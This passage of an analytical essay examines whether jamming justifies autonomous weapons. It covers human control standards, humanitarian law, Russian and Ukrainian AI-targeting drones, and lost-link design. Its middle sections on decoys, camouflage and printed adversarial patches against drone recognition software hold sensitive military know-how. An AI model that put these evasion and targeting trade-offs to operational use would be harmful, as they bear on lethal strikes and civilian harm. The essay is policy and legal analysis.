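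DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, uses the same aircraft in *The End of the Loop* to show that the term "in the loop" is ambiguous. An Air Force secretary described the human pilot as "calling plays" for the uncrewed jets. That pilot could be considered in the loop, but a former NATO secretary general considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of it. DiNapoli agrees with Horowitz that the Pentagon should drop the term, but he wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control" as its standard, with controls at several stages of a weapon's development and use.

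Horowitz is much more cautious about his last case, an autonomous tank. It would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could meet so many situations and targets, and he expects it to need close human oversight and narrow missions. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify when the battlefield is "cleaner". The drones that jamming defeats in Ukraine mostly attack vehicles and positions on the ground, so their surroundings resemble the tank's more than the missile's.

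A human-in-the-loop requirement means that a human must approve each attack. A commander who sends aircraft to hunt bombers has not approved an attack on any particular bomber, so even if Horowitz is right, his cases do not show that a weapon can meet the requirement while it hunts for targets out of contact. Horowitz is proposing a different standard, which a jammed weapon could meet.

### What the commander does not know

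Article 36, the campaign group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, objects that approval before launch leaves too much undecided. According to its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the key feature of an autonomous weapon is that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of the strike after the human's decision. A commander may therefore approve attacks on armoured vehicles in a valley without knowing which vehicle the weapon will hit or who will be standing next to it.

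Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, consider control at the point of use more important than control at earlier stages, such as research and development. For this control, they require that the operator understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* likewise says that earlier human input cannot substitute for control at the point of use.

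The pilot who launches Horowitz's missile might meet the first two conditions, but could not question the missile's choice of target or abort the attack. An operator using terminal lock-on does much better, because the operator chooses the target and loses only the ability to abort if the link fails.

Horowitz replies that meaningful human control demands more supervision than many existing precision weapons have, let alone unguided ones. This is a strong objection to requiring that a human always be able to abort an attack, since that requirement would rule out ordinary artillery. It is a much weaker objection to requiring that a human know what the weapon will hit, because the gunner of a Javelin missile meets that requirement by seeing the target tank before firing, despite being unable to recall the missile afterwards.

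The Phalanx is a harder case for both sides. It selects its own targets, yet it worries critics less than newer weapons do. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that the user of such a defensive system is present, can notice changes and switch it off, and knows roughly what will trigger it, because it fires at simple targets such as incoming missiles. But Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air-defence systems, concluded that automation has left operators with a minimal but "impossibly complex" role. They examined failures including the shooting down of three airliners, among them Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, and the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft.

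None of those failures involved a Phalanx, so they are only indirect evidence about that gun. They do show that a human with a working connection to a weapon may still lack control of it. People were operating the weapons in all of these cases, but they did not have the time or understanding to avoid the mistake.

### How quickly a decision ages

The facts behind a human decision to attack can change before the weapon hits. A drone that locks on at 500 metres and flies at 25 metres a second reaches its target in 20 seconds. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 30 metres in that time. If the operator saw nobody within 30 metres of the target, nobody walking at that speed can reach it before the drone does. If the drone locks on from 2 kilometres, the flight takes 80 seconds, and a person could walk 120 metres.

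If a munition searches for an hour before it strikes, the same walker may have gone more than 5 kilometres. The walker could be anywhere in an area of about 90 square kilometres, and no operator could check all of it before launch. The area grows with the square of the time, so waiting 180 times as long makes it about 32,000 times as large.

Vehicles make the problem worse. If civilian vehicles come down a road at random, one every half hour on average, the chance that at least one arrives is about 1 percent in the 20 seconds after lock-on and about 86 percent within an hour.

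This table orders several weapons roughly by what the human knew about the target and how old that knowledge would be at impact. Horowitz gives no flight times for his imagined weapons, so the age of that knowledge is a rough guess for them.

| Weapon | What the human knew | Age at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | The object and its surroundings, on live video | Under a second |
| Drone with lock-on from 500 metres | The object and its surroundings at lock-on | 20 seconds |
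| Phalanx in automatic mode | That missiles were attacking the ship | Seconds, while the operator watches |
| Missile that finds its target after launch | That enemy aircraft were probably in that part of the sky | A few minutes |
| Munition that searches for an hour | The kind of vehicle to attack, and the area | Up to an hour |
| Uncrewed jet hunting bombers | The kind of aircraft to attack, and the war zone | Perhaps hours |
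| Autonomous tank | The mission and the kinds of target it might meet | Perhaps hours or days |
| Landmine | Where it lay, and what would set it off | Months or years |

The landmine belongs in the table because, as Lundgren and Wood point out, it meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which does not require a computer.

How long a decision to attack stays sound depends on how fast the facts behind it can change. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which would take about four hours to cover at the speed of an airliner. A bunker will still be there when the missile arrives, although the people around it may have changed. Four-hour-old information about a truck's location is almost worthless.

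Schmitt and Thurnher accept this even though they defend autonomous weapons. They write that the more time has passed since a human last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. They add that where jamming is common, the last chance for human judgment will most likely be at launch. Jamming therefore makes a weapon that can choose for itself more attractive, but it also requires the commander to know more before releasing it.

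In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) similarly distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A weapon on a tight leash strikes soon after launch and chooses among a few targets that its user is already watching. One on a long leash may travel or wait for a long time and attack things that nobody had singled out. Sparrow thinks the user of a tight-leash weapon can take responsibility for checking the targets. He is undecided about long-leash weapons. He can imagine a risk low enough to accept, but still feels it would be wrong to launch something that might strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

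### Hard cases for terminal lock-on

Terminal lock-on puts a weapon on a very tight leash, but a good deal can happen in 20 seconds.

The target might be a soldier at a machine gun who drops the gun and raises both hands ten seconds before impact. The target was lawful when the operator chose it, but the law forbids attacking a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as surrendering. If the operator's screen has gone blank, nobody on the attacking side can recognise the surrender. Sparrow discusses a ship that surrenders while a torpedo is chasing it, on a run that may last up to 40 minutes. He calls the sinking "a tragedy, but not a war crime", provided the ship had given no sign of surrender before the launch. The same reasoning applies to a drone that flies for 20 seconds.

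The case is more uncomfortable if the link fails in only one direction. A jammer beside the target may block the operator's commands before it blocks the video, so the operator could watch the surrender but be unable to turn the drone away. If both directions still work, the operator has to abort the attack, and it would be unlawful to use a system in this way if it did not respond to the command.

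Software is unlikely to solve this problem soon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that a soldier laying down a weapon and one about to shoulder it may look alike to a sensor. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses this kind of objection and defends autonomous weapons, despite their limitations, as a step towards less brutal warfare. Surrender may be easier to recognise when it involves vehicles. Sparrow notes that tank crews surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out, and thinks a machine could plausibly learn to recognise that.

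In another case, an ambulance pulls up beside the truck after lock-on. The operator still chose the truck, but the judgment about civilian harm is now wrong. At 60 kilometres an hour, the ambulance could have been 330 metres away when the operator marked the target. Even if it was in the picture, the operator might not have recognised it, because a cheap wide-angle camera shows little detail at 500 metres. Marking the target from further away keeps the drone clear of the jammer for longer, but gives the operator a worse view and leaves more time for the scene to change before the strike.

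The operator's choice of target is less secure if the truck passes behind some trees and the software then follows a different truck. If the tracker drifts onto a bush, the drone has missed, much as a badly aimed shell can. But the same drone may also be designed to look for the nearest similar vehicle, in which case the software has selected a new target and no human has approved the attack.

Designers could limit such switches. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 33 metres in two seconds, so after a two-second gap the software could reject any vehicle further than that from the target's last known position. This would exclude a truck parked 100 metres away but not necessarily the next one in a convoy. The software could also abandon the attack whenever it lost the target for more than a moment, though this would end some attacks that would have succeeded.

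Finally, the operator might mark an area instead of an object. If the drone flies into a marked trench, the operator chose the target, because the operator wants to hit the trench itself. But if the drone searches a marked stretch of road for a vehicle, the software chooses the target. The difference may be small when the operator can see three tanks and nothing else in the area, and the drone strikes one of them 20 seconds later. It becomes large when the area is a whole village or the operator cannot see what is in it. If a rule treated every marked area as human selection of a target, a force could describe an hour-long search as terminal lock-on.

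The ICRC makes a similar distinction. It states in its position paper that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The surrendering soldier and the ambulance are therefore problems that arise with a weapon whose target a human chose. The problems of autonomous weapons arise when a tracker switches to a new truck or a drone searches a marked road.

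### When nobody can call off the attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. If they learn that it is not, or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians, they must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts most of these rules as customary law. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an operator does not break the law by failing to send an order when jamming makes that impossible.

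But the attacker often chose a weapon that nobody could recall, and the duty to use the least harmful means that would work equally well applies to that choice. If a road carries civilian traffic and a fibre-optic drone could reach the target just as well, this duty favours the fibre-optic drone, because its operator can still turn it away. Before marking the truck, the operator of a drone with lock-on may also have to ask a reconnaissance crew with a better camera what is near it. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly argue that users of autonomous weapons must use other sensors when doing so is practical and would noticeably improve identification.

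An attacker also has to weigh civilian harm early, because the test is whether they could expect excessive harm when deciding to attack. An ambulance that nobody could have foreseen does not make the attack unlawful after the fact, though an ambulance outside a hospital is foreseeable. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a commander could set a limit in advance, such as accepting the expected death of one civilian for the destruction of an enemy tank in intense fighting, and program the weapon not to fire if the expected harm exceeds it. But they recognise that the value of a target changes. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is more valuable than destroying the same tank far from the front. A reasonable limit may therefore become too permissive within hours, and a weapon without a link cannot receive a new one.

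The ICRC reads these duties very strictly for a weapon that selects its own targets. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with such a weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last time a human can make the legal judgment. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. If a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate.

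The ICRC also holds that instructions issued before an attack are not enough, since the duty to cancel continues during the attack. Horowitz's missile makes this hard to apply literally. If a continuing duty meant that someone must always be able to cancel, a shell would be unlawful once it left the barrel. A more workable reading is that the duty lasts as long as anyone can act on it, and that a force must justify in advance any period in which nobody can. Twenty seconds without a link is fairly easy to justify if the target is a truck that an operator has just examined, but an hour is much harder if the weapon may strike whatever vehicle turns up, especially if the commander knew before launch that the enemy would cut the link.

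### Limits on time, area and target type

One way to justify a period without a live link is to restrict what the weapon can do during it. Sparrow points to an early example, a 1907 treaty that bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. The treaty limits how long a mine can drift without anyone in control, but does not require anyone to watch it.

The ICRC wants a treaty that does this for autonomous weapons. It would ban those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict or explain, and all that target people. The ICRC's latest restatement, ICRC (2026), asks states to restrict the remaining weapons by type of target and by the duration, scale and geographic scope of their use. Under the 2025 paper's proposal, these weapons could attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian truck becomes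 a military target only while soldiers are using it, and the ICRC warns that a weapon designed to detect and attack such trucks could easily strike similar ones carrying fleeing civilians.

This target rule would have excluded the fuel canisters that Russian drones were seeking in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because fuel canisters are not military by nature. It would also exclude some of the targets that forces most want to hit behind the front, where supplies often travel in ordinary trucks. The rule works best in places with few civilian objects that the weapon could mistake for targets. Sparrow's example is the American CAPTOR, a torpedo-releasing mine that attacked only submerged enemy submarines, so it had little chance of hitting anything civilian or anyone who had surrendered.

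A time limit leaves less time for circumstances to change after the human decision. On the road where a civilian vehicle arrives every half hour on average, cutting the search from an hour to five minutes reduces the chance of meeting one from 86 to about 15 percent. A limit on area has a similar effect, because fewer people and vehicles can wander into a smaller space. But an area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position, and an enemy who jams the control link may well be interfering with satellite navigation too. Limiting the number of strikes does little for a drone that can explode only once, unless the limit also covers how many drones a force releases together.

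Even strict limits cannot replace everything a human does over a link. They do not help a weapon recognise a surrender or detect that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a weapon ordered to attack tanks in a certain valley might hit its own side's if they advanced faster than planned. A person with a working link could hear about the advance from someone else and stop the attack, whereas the weapon has only its sensors and instructions.

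The ICRC (2022) proposes its limits in addition to requirements for effective human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. Article 36 also supports the limits. It accepts that self-destruct and deactivation mechanisms could help enforce them, but cautions against treating such mechanisms as a solution in themselves. Someone who uses these proposals to justify a weapon that nobody can contact is therefore adopting only part of them.

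The limits also fit poorly with the missions where jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy. A drone flying at 25 metres a second needs 40 minutes to reach a road 60 kilometres behind the front. Even if its software may search for only five minutes after that, the commander's knowledge could be 45 minutes old when the drone strikes, because it dates from launch. A brief message just before the search, confirming from recent reconnaissance that the road was clear of civilians, would make that knowledge much more current. The drone would need a working link for only a few seconds to receive it.

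## Whether onboard target selection is harder to defeat than a remote operator

The jamming argument's fourth premise is that a weapon acting on its own is harder to defeat than one that needs its operator. This is plainly true against an enemy whose only defence is a jammer, since a drone that finds its own target has no control link to cut. But an enemy whose jammers stop working will look for another defence, such as shooting the drone down, spoofing its navigation, disguising the real targets or setting up decoys.

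### What Russia and Ukraine have fielded

Russia's V2U, a propeller-driven drone about 1.2 metres across, first appeared along the front in spring 2025. It flies for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour and carries a 2.9-kilogram shaped charge, enough to wreck a vehicle. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, its software compares the camera picture with stored images of tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defences. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described what appears to be the same drone. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups of two to six, and no operator had to approve the final strike. That was a small number compared with the more than 200,000 drones Ukraine alone was using each month.

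Human pilots remotely controlled earlier versions of the Molniya drone. On July 1, 2026, BlackSeaNews reported in *Дрони "Молнія" почали атакувати об’єкти без антени управління* that a Molniya with no control antenna had hit a target in Ukraine. Two days later, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, described AI-equipped Molniyas as a common sight over Zaporizhzhia.

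A drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that human operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall before it reached them.

Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the Molniya wreckage. These small computers cost a few hundred dollars and are easy to buy through resellers, although Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

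Ukraine is also moving toward onboard target selection. ZN.ua's *Понад 70 систем із ШІ* reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI systems, some for target recognition, and that the defence ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone. The Khartiia brigade flies Bumblebee drones made by Swift Beat, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) describes Bumblebee software that selects a target from a stored database and attacks it, with or without a pilot. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country has also tested drones in Crimea that select their own targets, although the ministry requires a human to verify each target.

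### Doubts about full autonomy

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal and works out for itself how to achieve it. It later seems to contradict this by warning that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Perhaps the V2U can complete an attack alone but cannot plan a mission, in which case both statements could be true under different definitions. The second, stronger statement also supports the argument of the passage it appears in, which urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now.

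Earlier in the year, before the Molniya discoveries, Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers and analysts and concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told the outlet that the automatic decision-making component was "still missing", although the institute had relayed reports a year earlier of a Russian drone that could strike without anyone's approval. "Walrus", a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, thought both sides already had the capability but seldom used it.

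The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger than a manufacturer's claim, though it has gaps. A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but not that software chose the target, because a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a link. The computer module is more informative. It was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed what the drone would recognise and attack. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, notes that the original article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The reporters photographed modules inside two other drones. The account of the fatal drone therefore relies on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the debris.

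Whether such a drone counts as fully autonomous matters little for the fourth premise. Jamming can no longer stop a Molniya that flies to a petrol station and looks for a tank there, even though a human chose the station. Reliability is a more important doubt. The National Guard programmer "Jack" said that everyone was experimenting with weapons that search, identify and attack without supervision, but that nobody had cleanly solved the problems of reliability and identification.

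### What an enemy can attack instead of the link

The simplest defence is to shoot the drone down. Ukrainian interceptor drones destroyed AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). But the drones are hard to find in time. The six or so that attacked Zaporizhzhia on July 6 transmitted no radio signals, and Zakharchenko reported that the new Molniyas might evade conventional drone detectors. Autonomy therefore gives the attacker some surprise as well as protection from jamming, though a fibre-optic drone gives the same surprise under a pilot's control.

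False navigation signals are a weaker defence than they used to be. The V2U carries a satellite navigation receiver, which an enemy can jam or spoof. As a backup, the drone compares its camera picture with a stored map. This becomes less accurate at low altitude, so the drone also uses a laser to measure the rise and fall of the ground beneath it. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) describes Susanin, a camera-based navigation module that runs on a computer the size of a credit card. Russia uses it on the Molniya and on two of its newer long-range drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5.

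Snow can change the look of the ground enough to confuse camera navigation software trained on summer pictures. Position errors also do more harm when a drone chooses its own targets. If a false signal shifts a drone's calculated position by 2 kilometres, a pilot can see that the drone is over the wrong road, but an autonomous drone may search that road and attack whatever it finds there.

#### Changing what the target looks like

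Recognition software scores how closely each object resembles those in its training images, and the drone attacks if the score passes a threshold. A defender can lower the score by changing the object's appearance. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases, Russian crews repainted their planes and put tyres on them so that the aircraft would no longer match the images loaded into a drone. By 2026, Russia was also trying striped "zebra" camouflage. Chapple (2026), in *Камуфляж «зебри»*, quotes the reasoning that a pattern missing from the drone's database should make the drone less effective.

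Ordinary concealment may also work against onboard target selection. The Institute for the Study of War noted that footage of Russia's Lancet drones showed successful strikes on artillery and rocket launchers, but no attacks on camouflaged targets. Smoke can hide a vehicle from an ordinary camera. A remote pilot who saw a truck drive into the smoke can wait for it on the other side, but a drone that selects its own targets may not search there if it arrives after the truck has disappeared.

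A designer can respond by lowering the threshold so that the drone attacks objects that resemble a tank less closely. But this makes the drone easier to fool with a dummy and more likely to attack a tractor. A defender can exploit this tradeoff by combining camouflage with decoys, because adjusting the threshold to counter one makes the drone more vulnerable to the other.

The problem is worse when real targets are scarce. Suppose a drone searches an area containing two tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. If its software recognises 90 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, it will on average detect 1.8 real tanks and 2 false ones. More than half of its detections would be wrong despite its low error rates. If a pilot marks a tank on the screen before lock-on, the software can skip most of this search.

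#### Giving the drone something false to attack

In November 2026, Russian troops were building false firing positions with mannequins in occupied Ukraine. The Ukrainian agency UNN, in *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026), described them as an attempt to distract drones that use machine vision, and Miller (2026), in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*, also reported the tactic. A mannequin should work best against a drone with broad instructions, because those instructions would not exclude a dummy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the ten quadcopters that Ukraine reportedly sent towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 were instructed to destroy everything they encountered.

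If a drone cannot tell decoys from real targets and picks among them at random, its hit rate falls as follows:

hit rate with decoys = hit rate without decoys × real targets ÷ (real targets + decoys)

Three decoys for every real truck would cut a hit rate of 40 percent to 10 percent. Adding four more would cut it only to 5 percent, so the first few decoys provide most of the protection. Decoys are worthwhile if each costs less than the drones it attracts, and a decoy that survives a near miss can attract another drone.

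These calculations assume that the decoys are convincing, but there is little public evidence of how well they fool software. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recommends aiming decoys at automated recognition but acknowledges proposing this effect without having observed it in combat. Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and then founded a company that makes decoys, so this caution carries some weight. A new decoy may work for a while, but once the enemy has confirmed examples, they can train their software to label it as a fake, and the defender then needs another design.

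A defender who can obtain the software has a further advantage. The people who read the Molniya's module learned which objects it searched for, and could in principle cover real propane tanks or put up false ones. They could also test a decoy hundreds of times against a captured drone before using it, which they could not do with an enemy's human pilot. Encrypting the software would make this harder, and the Russians will presumably do so in future.

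#### Printed patterns that confuse recognition software

A computer can also search for a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, that makes a particular recogniser overlook the vehicle carrying it. A person would still see a vehicle, with an odd sticker on its roof. It is easier to make a patch work on a digital image, where the computer controls every pixel, than on a muddy truck in changing light.

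Recent research has concentrated on this difficulty. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines whether patches still fool a detector after they are printed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) considers a camera almost directly overhead and restricts the designs to colours that inks can reproduce. *R-PGA* (2026) designs camouflage on a three-dimensional model with adjustable lighting, so that the pattern does not depend on one time of day.

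Adversarial patches face other difficulties in combat. A V2U approaches low and dives at an angle, so a pattern designed for an overhead camera may look different from that angle. The defender may not know which recogniser the drone uses, and a patch that fools one can fail against another. With a wide-angle, 640-pixel camera, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a one-metre patch would not fill one pixel. At 50 metres the patch would be about six pixels wide, but a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour would then be three seconds from impact. A pattern across the whole vehicle would be visible from further away. For now, mannequins and nets are probably a more practical defence than adversarial patches.

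### Whether decoys fool people less often

Decoys fooled people long before recognition software existed. In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post, pretending to be in a trench that Russian troops might have taken. Two minutes later, a drone above the trench filmed two soldiers coming out to check the call, with what looked like a prisoner. The Russians had believed the call enough to reveal themselves, but they had also sent someone to look, which a drone on a one-way flight cannot do.

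Both armies still put effort into deceiving human pilots. *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, December 2026) describes dummy launchers that Russian troops leave in plain view near real ones that they have hidden much better. *Без права на ошибку* (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026) portrays a Russian operator who sees several apparent targets on his screen, only two of them real. The others are heat traps, false transmitters and a dummy made of plywood and canvas. The operator recognises all the decoys, but Rossiyskaya Gazeta is a Russian state newspaper and would be expected to show him succeeding.

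Direct comparisons between people and software are scarce, but an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces gave one to Euromaidan Press. In tests at the front, drones with AI often overlooked targets that good pilots could see. Although the developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, it "still misses quite a lot". The officer gave no figures and expected the software to improve. This seems to conflict with the CSIS finding that regularly updated software can recognize decoys that fool people. Both could be true, because software that is good at recognizing familiar decoys may still overlook a tank under a tree.

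Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, gave a more optimistic figure. He said his company's software identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that its next version should match the best drone pilots. In the demonstration Euromaidan Press saw, a percentage appeared on the screen above each vehicle. These percentages show the software's confidence, which can differ from how often it is right, and a good decoy would also receive a high score.

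People and software also differ in how their mistakes spread. If one pilot attacks a plywood launcher, another may notice that it has left no tracks in the mud and warn the rest of the unit by radio that afternoon. Drones with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fools one may fool the others. Correcting the mistake requires training the software on new pictures and updating every drone. But after the update, all the drones recognise the decoy, including those whose crews have never seen it.

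Keeping a human in the loop does not provide the full benefit of human judgement if software chooses what the operator sees. Molfar and AIN cite research from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on systems in which the machine selects possible targets and a person makes the final decision. Operators may trust the machine's suggestions over their own assessment, especially when suggestions come quickly. A decoy that fools the software would then have a good chance of fooling the operator too. A remote operator therefore has the largest advantage over onboard target selection when there is time to examine the scene, and a fairly small one when the operator only presses a button to confirm.

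### A model of 100 sorties

A simple model shows how jamming and decoys interact. It compares a link-only weapon, which fails if it loses its operator, with an autonomous weapon that always finds its own target, and with a fallback weapon that uses its operator while it can and chooses for itself only when cut off. The expected numbers of hits per 100 sorties are:

- link-only hits = 100 × (1 − chance of losing the link) × hit rate when linked
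- autonomous hits = 100 × hit rate when alone
- fallback hits = link-only hits + 100 × chance of losing the link × hit rate when alone

Suppose the link fails on 60 percent of sorties, and the weapon hits its target 70 percent of the time when linked and 40 percent when unlinked. The enemy then adds jammers, which raise link loss to 90 percent, and decoys, which cut the unlinked hit rate to 10 percent. Both before and after the enemy adapts, 5 percent of the sorties on which the fallback weapon loses its link end in a wrongful strike, meaning one that hits civilians or something else it should not have attacked. All of these rates are invented for illustration.

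| | Before the enemy adapts | After the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Link-only weapon, hits | 28 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapon, hits | 40 | 10 |
| Fallback weapon, hits | 52 | 16 |
| Fallback weapon, wrongful strikes after losing its link | 3 | 4.5 |

In this example, the autonomous weapon beats the link-only one both before and after the enemy adapts, as the fourth premise implies. But the result depends on how often the link fails. If only 30 percent of sorties lost the link, the link-only weapon would score 49 hits to the autonomous weapon's 40. Jajcay's team lost close to that share of flights to enemy jamming. A drone on a fibre-optic cable might score even more hits if the cable seldom broke.

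The model's assumption that decoys fool only software also favors the human operator after the enemy adapts. If decoys also cut the hit rate of linked sorties from 70 to 50 percent, the scores become 5 for the link-only weapon, 10 for the autonomous one and 14 for the fallback, which leaves their order unchanged.

The fallback weapon always scores at least as many hits as the link-only one, because it does everything the link-only weapon does and also hits on some sorties that would otherwise have failed. The extra equipment has to be affordable, but that condition is easy to meet. If a Jetson module adds $300 to a $500 flight, the cost per hit falls from about $1,790 to $1,540 before the enemy adapts, and from about $7,140 to $5,000 afterwards. The module saves more after the enemy adapts because the link-only weapon then hits so rarely.

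The fallback is therefore better if only hits count, but the serious dispute is about the wrongful strikes it adds. Before the enemy adapts, it adds 24 hits and 3 wrongful strikes, or 8 hits for each wrongful strike. Afterwards, it adds 9 hits and 4.5 wrongful strikes, or 2 hits for each. If decoys and disguises also doubled the rate of wrongful strikes to 10 percent, the fallback would add 9 wrongful strikes, one for every hit gained.

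Molfar and AIN argue that an error rate of even 25 percent would not matter to a force with enough cheap autonomous weapons, because their numbers would make up for it. This is reasonable if an error only wastes a drone. But a force that sends 1,000 drones instead of 100 can expect ten times as many errors as well as ten times as many hits, and the extra hits do not help the people near a mistaken target. Adding drones also improves the odds of hitting the target less than it seems to. If four drones each had an independent 25 percent chance of error, all four would fail only 0.4 percent of the time, but four drones with the same software may all attack the same decoy.

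The enemy has some control over how many wrongful strikes occur. Switching on more jammers increases the number of drones that must select targets without an operator. Hiding real equipment makes those drones search longer among things that are not targets, and placing decoys beside houses can draw attacks towards the people inside. The law forbids using civilians as a shield, but an attacker cannot count on the enemy to obey it. Russia's mannequins are in occupied parts of Ukraine, so a Ukrainian drone that hit the wrong target while searching for soldiers there might kill Ukrainian citizens.

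## What a weapon should do when its link fails

The jamming argument's fifth premise is that a weapon that stops when it loses its link is worse than one that carries on. But a drone carrying a live explosive 100 metres up cannot simply stop. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 framework for robots, makes the similar point that halting at once can be unsafe for a machine that is balancing, supporting a person or holding something hazardous. The safest state therefore depends on the machine and its task.

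### Six kinds of lost-link behaviour

This table lists the main choices, from the least freedom to the most.

| After losing the link, the weapon... | What the enemy gains by jamming | What civilians risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes or destroys itself | An end to the attack and the loss of the drone | Explosives or wreckage falling wherever the link failed |
| Returns to its crew | An end to the attack, though the drone may fly again | An armed drone coming down on the way back |
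| Waits for the link | Time, until the battery runs out | A drone falling on whatever is below it |
| Finishes an attack on a marked target | Nothing, if the operator has already marked the target | Harm to anyone who arrives after the marking, because nobody can abort |
| Attacks only a narrow class, such as radars or ships | Protection for everything outside that class | An attack on something similar, such as an airport radar or a ferry |
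| Searches and attacks freely | Little protection, but some control over when the software starts choosing | An attack on anything the software mistakes for a target |

Makers of reusable drones often program them to return when they lose their link. DeltaQuad's manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives return as the default after 60 seconds without a link. Skydio, an American manufacturer, has its drones begin their return procedure at once, but the first step is to try to reconnect for a period the operator can set. These delays matter in combat because a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in 60 seconds, which could take it all the way through a portable jammer's range.

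Return suits an attack drone less well. A drone that can fly 60 kilometres one way can go only 30 kilometres out if it has to keep enough power to come back. Its crew must then recover a live explosive, and the enemy may follow the drone to them. It may also fail to come back at all, as happened to a US Army Shadow drone that Mark describes in *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*

How long a weapon should wait or carry on depends partly on whether the link is likely to come back. *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft* (Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for balancing the value of more surveillance against the risk of a malfunction or collision, taking into account that the link may return. The example is an unarmed drone watching a wildfire near crewed aircraft. A weapon's designers would also have to consider wrongful strikes. In the 100-sortie model,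 once the enemy has adapted, letting the weapon choose for itself is worthwhile only if the value of a hit is more than half the harm of a wrongful strike.

A drone can also do useful work while cut off. Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer, described one way in a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute. Jamming isolates a small drone soon after launch, so it flies to a series of areas that its unit chose beforehand and looks for equipment on a list of valuable targets. When it finds some, it calculates its coordinates and flies back towards the operator until it can report them. Artillery can then attack, so the drone does not have to use its own explosive. This would work better against a parked rocket launcher than a moving truck, which could travel 2 kilometres in the two minutes the drone might need to regain contact.

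If the link fails during an attack on a marked target, finishing the attack usually makes more sense than stopping, since the main loss is the chance to call it off. *Loitering Munitions Unpredictability*, a report on drones that circle an area before attacking, found that manufacturers advertise most of them as letting the operator authorise and abort each strike over the datalink. A force could set such a weapon to finish its attack in open country but turn away over a town, where the chance to abort matters more.

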